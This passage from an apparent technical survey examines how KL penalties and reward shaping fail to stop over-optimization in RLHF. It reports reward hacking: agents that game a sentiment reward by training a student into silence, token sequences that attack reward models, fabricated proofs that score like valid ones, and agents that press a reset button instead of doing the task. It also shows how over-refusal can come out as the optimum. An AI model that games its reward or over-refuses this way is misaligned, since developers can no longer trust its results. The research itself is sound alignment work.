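| 1,000,000 | once in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

As t grows, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the extreme answers rises slowly, but the new model gives those answers much less often, so the KL penalty falls toward zero. If the new model gave them with probability 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, the average error would grow without limit while the KL penalty still approached zero.

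Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility V is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward can therefore become arbitrarily large while the answers are no better than before training. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people optimize it.

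The formula for the optimum also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalizing sum Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which is then infinite at every β. The objective has no finite optimum however large β is, so it is open-ended despite the penalty.

This cannot happen when the reference model's error has light tails. If the error exceeded t with probability e^(−t), for example, the same trick would raise the average error by 10, but the KL divergence would approach 10 nats instead of zero. In general, a limit on the KL divergence limits the average of any light-tailed quantity.

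If the error X and the utility V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then true utility rises without limit as β approaches zero. This is because exp((X + V)/β) equals exp(X/β) times exp(V/β), so the optimum reweights utility exactly as it would if there were no error.

Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only on answers with utility between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. But they are larger than the differences in utility, so very high proxy rewards come almost entirely from these middling answers.

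### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that gave this answer 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model. With the same divergence, a model could give only the top-scoring 1 in 600,000 of the reference model's answers, which would gain far more.

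These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a practical problem for these models. Training also can't reinforce an extreme answer until it samples one, and a developer could easily spot a reward thousands of times larger than usual. Kwa and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that policies with this failure exist, and that the policy a run reaches depends on how training proceeds.

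But light tails don't make the KL anchor sufficient. Reward models with light tails still show over-optimization, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on utility. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback succeeds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* dates from 2024 and measures only two small reward models on one kind of task. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the shape of the tail as varying from prompt to prompt, in which case a pooled measurement could miss the dangerous prompts.

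### Penalizing large ratios more

The simplest protection is a bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, because the normalizing sum is then always finite. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding a reward can introduce its own error. If a developer clips the profits and losses of a stock-trading agent, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The order-2 version is

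log Σ π(y)²/π₀(y),

where π is the new model and π₀ the reference model. This is the logarithm of the average ratio, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm. In the four rows of the table above, it comes to 9.2, 11.5, 13.8 and 18.4 nats. The trick gets more expensive as t grows, instead of cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in average reward for any tail that falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ above 0. This includes many heavy tails, but not the example's 1/t³ tail. The order-2 divergence still limits the gain in that case because the error has finite variance under the reference model.

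The Rényi constraint also has a definite optimum. For order 2, the optimal probability of an answer y is proportional to π₀(y) times the amount by which its reward exceeds some threshold, and is zero below the threshold. Above the threshold, an answer's weight relative to π₀ therefore grows linearly with its reward, whereas under the KL anchor it grows exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward from a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model's score to stand in for true quality. Ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically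 rose and levelled off.

They also trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with strange token sequences. Under the KL penalty, the rewards became heavy-tailed without any artificial transformation. A second reward model's score eventually declined under the KL penalty but levelled off under Rényi penalties. The earlier measurements are therefore less reassuring, because a reward model can appear light-tailed on ordinary answers but not on the ones that optimization finds.

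The comparison may overstate the advantage of the Rényi divergence, since part of the benefit could come from a stronger penalty. All the runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two models. It's also uncertain whether developers will adopt the Rényi divergence. Lambert observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in research and then disappeared in the next iteration of models.

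### An optimum with little variety

Even when the optimum exists, it may be much narrower than a developer expects. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the optimum:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

The normalizing sum cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so a developer can calculate that ratio exactly. Training multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards.

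| β | Odds multiplied by, for a reward difference of 0.01 | For a difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | about 10^43 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. Suppose a reward model gives a refusal 0.80 and a careful, helpful answer 0.79 on a borderline question. The difference is probably well within the reward model's error, but at this β the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the refusal over the answer by 22,000. A model that refuses too often could then be the correct solution to the stated objective.

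When two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β, as the filtered model does. Lowering β therefore can't make a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent correct one. In creative writing or drug discovery, a developer may want the rare answers too.

### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves rewards below a chosen threshold unchanged. Among the answers above it, it picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

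r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)).

MARA gives rare good answers a reward bonus that exactly offsets their low probability under the reference model. In the previous section's three-answer example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it raises the second answer's reward from 1 to 1.26. The optimal probabilities change from 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03 to 0.49, 0.49 and 0.03.

In the first test of MARA, a 3-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2". With ordinary KL-anchored training, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one run, usually "1", which the reference model already favored. With MARA, the model wrote both about equally often in many runs and still learned the required format.

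The shape of the optimum can't fully explain why the ordinary runs collapsed. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the reference model's odds between them. Unless the reference model almost never wrote one of the numbers, something else caused the rest of the collapse, perhaps the sampling noise that Huang and colleagues analyzed.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the training process. It argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes outcome probabilities proportional to their rewards.

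The results on harder tasks were positive but modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on open-ended requests, then used a reward model that they hadn't used in training to score its answers to a separate test set. They also counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave.

| Method | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
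| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with KL(new‖reference) | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with KL(reference‖new) | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors were about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the count, so the gains in variety are within or near the noise. MARA did no better than GRPO on a measure of variety in meaning. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4 to 12 percent more unique high-scoring molecules than an established method.

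For safety training, MARA also removes a protection. Suppose an answer passes a faulty check, but the reference model would give it only once in 10^20 samples. The optimum of the ordinary KL-regularized objective keeps it that rare relative to normal passing answers, while MARA's optimum makes it as probable as the most common passing answer. If strange passing answers greatly outnumber normal ones, they could receive most of the probability. Training may never sample them, but then the protection comes from incomplete optimization rather than the objective.

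### Does the order of the KL matter?

Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence for the loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes it to the mode-seeking behavior of reverse KL, KL(model‖target), and approximates forward KL instead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that reinforcement learning research has largely overlooked other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues respond that minimizing either direction brings a flexible enough model to the same target, so a narrow target gives a narrow model.

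They also warn against confusing two uses of forward KL. Minimizing KL(target‖model) trains the model toward a chosen target. Adding KL(reference‖new) to the reward as a penalty gives a different optimum, which can also be narrow. At that optimum, an answer's probability is βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with Λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the network can represent its target. The order changes the optimum only when the network can't, and then it determines which approximation training produces.

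### A target the model can't represent

Dymetman's three-symbol example shows how bad the reverse-KL compromise can be when the model can't use the first symbol to choose a matching last one. Nine of the 27 sequences pass the check. The reference model has an entropy of about 3.1 nats, and the filtered model has about 2.0. Dymetman calculated all the probabilities exactly, so sampling noise doesn't affect them.

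| β | Entropy after training (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At β = 0.2, the model has learned to copy the previous symbol, which makes the first and last symbols match. At lower values of β, it gives nearly all its probability to one sequence and almost none to the other six passing sequences, which together have about 49 percent of the filtered model's probability.

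Dymetman found that, at small β, the trained model was 0.67 from the filtered model in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The closest model of the same kind that he found was 0.37 away.

The anchored objective does not select such a model because it scores models by pass rate minus β times KL(new‖reference). As β falls, a small advantage in pass rate outweighs a large difference in KL. Dymetman illustrates this with two distributions over five answers. One passes 93 percent of the time and is 0.07 from the filtered model. The other passes 98 percent of the time but assigns 88 percent of its probability to a single answer, which puts it 0.54 away. From his numbers, the second scores higher once β is below about 0.06.

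A distance of 0.37 still allows a failure rate of up to 37 percent, whereas the collapsed model almost never fails. A single stock refusal may be acceptable for dangerous requests, but the same collapse on ordinary requests would make the model much less useful.

Larger networks can face the same problem. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checks produce filtered models that no standard language model can match. Even a model that can represent the target may not reach it. When Dymetman let the last symbol depend on both earlier ones, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which suggests that lowering β in stages could help.

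Dymetman mainly recommends training toward the filtered model with forward KL or with a divergence between forward and reverse KL. He reports that Kruszewski and colleagues, including himself, found that divergences closer to forward KL preserved more variety but lowered precision. In safety training, developers facing that trade-off have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

### A reference model that only imitates people

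A reference model trained on human text only approximates the people who wrote that text, though developers often trust the model because of that training. Its errors matter more when another training process selects for outputs that exploit them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem.

Ordinary training on human text keeps KL(human‖imitator) small, and the anchor keeps KL(new‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(new‖human). Suppose a person would never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5 percent. This adds only 0.005 nats to KL(human‖imitator). If the new model copies the imitator exactly, KL(new‖imitator) is zero but KL(new‖human) is infinite.

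The new model can also make the action much more common. If the imitator gives an action probability p, making it certain produces a KL divergence of −log p nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the new model make any action certain if the imitator gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000.

In a new situation, an imitator has no record of what the person would do, so a careful one can't give a negligible probability to every action a human wouldn't take. Cohen and colleagues argue that it should be especially cautious about ruling out simple behavior, because simpler explanations of past data usually deserve more weight.

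### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues make this argument precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of sequence prediction that no computer can fully carry out. It gives every computable predictor an initial weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the predictor's program in bits. As data arrive, it shifts weight toward the predictors that gave the data higher probability.

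For any predictor that has fitted the person's behavior so far, and any event that has never happened, there is a second predictor that behaves identically until the event occurs and then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second program needs extra bits to describe the event, the reward function and the target reward level, plus a small constant for the search. No past data can distinguish the two predictors, so the second keeps at least 2^(−extra bits) of the first one's weight.

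The imitator therefore already gives the high-reward plan some probability. A new model can switch to that plan when the event occurs, and its KL divergence from the imitator will be at most about the number of extra bits in the description. If the description took 30 extra bits, for example, the divergence would be at most about 21 nats. This limit covers the model's whole lifetime, and it doesn't depend on whether the people in the data would ever behave that way.

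More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes harder to describe, which raises the KL penalty. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is slower than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows only that a plan with high reward and a small KL penalty exists. The plan is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires bad behavior and training is good enough to find the plan. Cohen and colleagues use other theoretical work to argue for the first condition, and say present systems are too weak to show the full failure.

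### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. In each conversation, the trained agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A sentiment classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores over 256 tokens of conversation. Mixtral was also the reference model.

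Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, because the agent either wasn't constrained by it or never learned. They instead built the agent so that its KL divergence over a whole conversation couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

The agents learned to stay silent because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for many replies. Agents with a KL budget of 20 nats used much of it to establish mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Agents with 10 nats did the same less reliably.

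GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 85 percent of pairs and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89 percent. It also judged the 10-nat agents' teaching better than the 20-nat agents' in 82 percent of pairs.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who wrote "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were more than 10 nats from human behavior even though they stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral, the imitator.

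When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, the 20-nat agents were silent more often and the 10-nat agents no less often, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. Once an agent has used some of its budget to start a pattern, repeating the pattern adds little divergence. Developers should therefore look at the total KL divergence of a conversation, since the average per token can be low even when behavior has changed permanently.

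The experiment supports the claim that a policy anchored to an imitator can amplify simple behavior while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't show that high-reward plans are generally simple. Silence was simple and happened to score well with this reward, but a different reward could have favored something complicated.

### An imitator that asks for help

Replacing the KL divergence with another distance can make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the limit is on total variation distance, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the reference model imitates people perfectly. A limit of 0.01 would let a model move 1 percent of its probability to the highest-reward action, even if people never take that action. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action to which the reference model gives zero probability.

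They propose changing the imitator instead. The new imitator keeps a set of the most plausible predictors of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any predictor gives it. The remaining probability becomes the chance of asking a human for help.

| | Action A | Action B | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Predictor 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
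| Predictor 3 | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

If one predictor in the set is exactly right about the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. KL(new‖imitator) is then at least as large as KL(new‖human), so a limit on the first also limits the second. If the correct predictor was among the candidates at the start, it stays in a large enough set with high probability. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

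The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, and the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite over infinite time. But someone still has to answer, and the imitator can need help with an unfamiliar situation at any point. The method may also limit a system that could outperform people by acting in ways they never would.

No one yet knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be a start. But they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because its members could all be wrong in the same way about what a person might do.

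## How does over-optimization grow with pressure, and can it be forecast?

A model's answers can be better partway through a training run than at the end, even if a KL penalty gives training a finite optimum and the reward contains no extreme errors. Over-optimization starts when true quality begins to fall while the proxy reward is still rising. Finding that point requires a measure of true quality, which usually means paying people to compare many answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people.

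### The gold and the proxy

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy with two methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

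With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of KL(new‖initial), and R the gain in gold score over the initial model. The curves that fitted best were

- for best-of-n, R = d(A − Bd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(A − B log d).

The constants A and B differ between methods and proxies. A determines the early gain, and B determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. In reinforcement learning, A was nearly the same for every proxy size, while B fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using a larger language model hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

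Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. Best-of-n peaks at d = A/(2B), with a gain of A²/(4B). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1), with a gain of B times that d. Dividing d and the gain by their values at the peak cancels A and B, so the following table applies to any proxy that obeys the formulas.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak's | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
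|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| half | 91% | 95% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| double | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 8 times | −234% | −11% |

The peaks are broad, which helps because the peak for reinforcement learning is hard to locate in advance. In an invented example, the peak is at 55 nats if A/B is 3 and at 99 nats if A/B is 3.3. A developer who assumed 3 when the true ratio was 3.3 would stop far too early but still get 96 percent of the possible gain. Overshooting the peak by a factor of eight in nats would leave the model worse than before training.

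### Stopping early or penalizing KL

These reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would. At a given KL divergence, it also raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

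If the result holds generally, the main benefit of a KL-anchored endpoint is that the run settles without anyone having to stop it. The developer still has to choose a β that makes it settle near the peak.

Fresh labels could help more. Suppose a developer splits a run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If A and B stay the same and the stages' distances add up, the formula gives an extra gain of B·d·log k. The gain at the peak of a single-stage run is B·d, so using four stages would more than double it. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and the result can't hold for arbitrarily many stages.

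### The same hump without a reward model

DPO and related methods over-optimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of true quality. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − βh), where h is the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it stops widening the gap once h reaches 1/β.

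Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. Many runs with a small β performed best after only a quarter of the data.

In this comparison, IPO, whose two-sided target pulls the gap back if it overshoots, generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β and over-optimized less. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline. SLiC, whose loss only goes flat past its threshold, performed much like DPO.

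Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of training pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so neither could be used to forecast over-optimization. The probability of preferred answers also fell while the models were still improving, so a drop in that probability isn't a reliable sign of over-optimization either.

Newer kinds of reward produce the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading answers to medical questions against lists of criteria. The gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72 percent.

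Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization increases. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount ranks them correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Other kinds of error can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A lot of damage can also occur at a small KL divergence, as in the silent-teacher experiment, so developers can't use KL divergence to determine which of two systems is more vulnerable.

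### The most reward a penalty allows

A developer can calculate how much reward the KL-anchored optimum π* would gain over the reference model π₀. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gain equals the penalty weight β (λ in the paper) times the Jeffreys divergence between π* and π₀, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The proof starts from the formula for π*, which is π₀ reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward.

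1. For every answer, log(π*/π₀) equals r/β − log Z.
2. Averaging this over answers from π* gives KL(π*‖π₀) = (average reward under π*)/β − log Z.
3. Averaging it over answers from π₀ gives −KL(π₀‖π*) = (average reward under π₀)/β − log Z.
4. Subtracting the third line from the second removes Z and leaves the sum of the two divergences equal to the reward gain divided by β.

In the earlier example with three answers and β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.12 and 0.21 nats. Half their sum is 0.167, which matches the rise in the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.967.

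A developer can estimate the gain without π* by sampling answers from the reference model, scoring them, and weighting each one by exp(r/β), as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the estimate converges, and in their tests it typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. It needs more when β is small and rare answers carry most of the weight. If such an answer appears once in 100,000 samples on average, a batch of 10,000 will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and the estimate will then be too low.

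In experiments on summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to this limit at every KL divergence, but PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after extensive tuning. The formula therefore gives a ceiling for reinforcement learning, but developers can't use it to predict what a particular run will reach.

The same method can estimate true quality if someone measures the true scores of the reference model's answers. The developer still weights each answer by its proxy reward, but averages the true scores. Repeating this for several values of β would show, before any training, roughly which value gives the highest true score at the optimum. It would also show how much harm the proxy's errors do, since a small β amplifies them as it does any other difference in reward. Averaging many independently trained reward models reduces these errors, except for those the models share.

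The earlier rule that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence seems to be a special case, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their result disproves it. If rewards on the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their formula gives a gain of exactly σ√(2·KL). With a pass-or-fail reward and an initial pass rate of 80 percent, the gain can never exceed 0.2, so the square-root rule does not hold. Both results describe the reward that training optimizes, whereas Gao and colleagues' B term measures the true quality lost because that reward is wrong.

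### The most reward the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term is the square-root rule. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of those is only so good.

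Suppose the fraction of answers that are relevant, p, is one in 1,000. With 100,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.3σ, and a KL budget above 5.3 nats can't raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit rises to 3.9σ and the largest useful budget to 7.6 nats. According to the formula, a developer should increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data, but nobody knows p for real prompts.

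In this theory, the gain levels off but doesn't fall, because the proxy in the proof gives an average score to any answer it has no evidence about. Real reward models can overrate unfamiliar answers, which is presumably why measured gains eventually fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M. The evidence is strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root, and with noisy labels log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The tests did not use human preferences or train a policy.

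### Rewards that level off

Another way to limit over-optimization is to change how much a high score counts. As Lambert explains, standard reward models give unbounded scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. If an answer scores 2.3 points above a reference answer, the predicted preference rate is 91 percent. It is 99 percent at 4.6 points and 99.9 percent at 6.9. The last 2.3 points raise the rate by only 0.9 percentage points, but they add as much raw reward as the first 2.3.

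Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the raw score r with

log σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is now the sigmoid function and r_ref is the score of a reference answer. This is the log-probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. It rises almost in a straight line well below the reference score and flattens out above it, with an upper limit of 0.

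Passing rewards through a log-sigmoid changes the optimum substantially. If one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, training on raw rewards with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, while training with the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion and 1.1. With the log-sigmoid, raising an already high score therefore has almost no effect, whether the increase reflects real quality or an error in the reward model.

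The log-sigmoid also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer beats its references 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45 percent of the time on one measure and 99 percent on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so training on that total doesn't favor the balanced answer. With log-sigmoid rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the balanced answer relative to the other by 1.8.

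*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref), which lies between 0 and 1, a method it calls Preference as Reward (PAR). The table gives the slope of each reward, which is how much the reward rises for each additional point of raw score.

| Score relative to the reference | Raw | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
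| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Both slopes fade at high scores without reaching zero, so neither function creates an endpoint without a KL penalty.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and a very weak KL penalty. A judge model then compared its answers to the starting model's, with a correction for length.

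| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward probably failed because its ceiling moved with the running mean of the model's scores, so it rose as the scores did. Fixed ceilings reduced over-optimization in a separate test, and so did a KL penalty ten times stronger. When training continued for a second pass, PAR's win rate held up, while the rescaled reward's fell.

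PAR's main benefit is that it matters less exactly when training stops. Fu and colleagues found that PAR barely improved a run's best checkpoint but kept the model near its best for longer. They also found that the training reward levels off during this period, which gives the developer a signal to stop.

PAR's benefit varied between models and algorithms. With PPO, raw rewards led to a win rate of zero on a 9-billion-parameter model, while PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward caused a collapse, and PAR had no clear advantage. The effect was also smaller with GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward, and it also fell with PAR, ending at about 0.62. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mostly helps by stabilizing the critic, a network that predicts future reward in PPO and that GRPO lacks. GRPO's scaling may also undo part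 of PAR's flattening of the rewards. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so the answers in a group of two get advantages of −1 and +1 whether their rewards are 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.998 and 0.999.

### Bands, targets and their limits

A training objective can also withhold a reward once a measure gets too high. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) examines models that learn to satisfy checkable instructions, such as a word limit, while their answers become less readable. One remedy adds a bonus for text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Without a cap, this bonus lowered response quality from 3.98 to 1.91 and more than tripled the length of the answers. Giving the bonus only inside a band of likelihoods kept quality at 4.01, compared with 3.51 when the band had no upper edge. However, the share of instructions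 satisfied rose by only 7 percentage points with the band, compared with 15 for the uncapped bonus.

A bounded reward still requires choosing where it should level off. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) uses the scores of real images to calibrate where its reward curve bends. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that a single target for all prompts can itself cause reward hacking, because the highest achievable reward differs between prompts. If honest answers to a hard prompt can score at most 3, a target of 5 rewards the model for exploiting errors in the reward model. Setting a reference score for each prompt, as the log-sigmoid and PAR do, reduces this problem.

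Reshaping the score cannot separate answers that already have the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed proxy scores equally.

Even when a bounded reward has a good optimum, it can also keep training from finding that optimum. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned extra reward, up to 0.75 per episode, for relieving simulated needs, and in some runs they could press a button that reset all the needs. They learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 runs with it. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, finishing the task earned more reward than any strategy that ignored it, and the optimal agent would have pressed the button once or twice before reaching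 the goal. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in every run of one set-up. These agents were far simpler than language models.

### What a developer can know in advance

Before training, a developer can estimate the highest proxy reward at each β and the KL divergence at which it occurs. The developer can also use results from smaller experiments to forecast true quality. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. Their forecasts also require gold scores to fit, and nobody has shown that the constants carry over to a new reward model or task.

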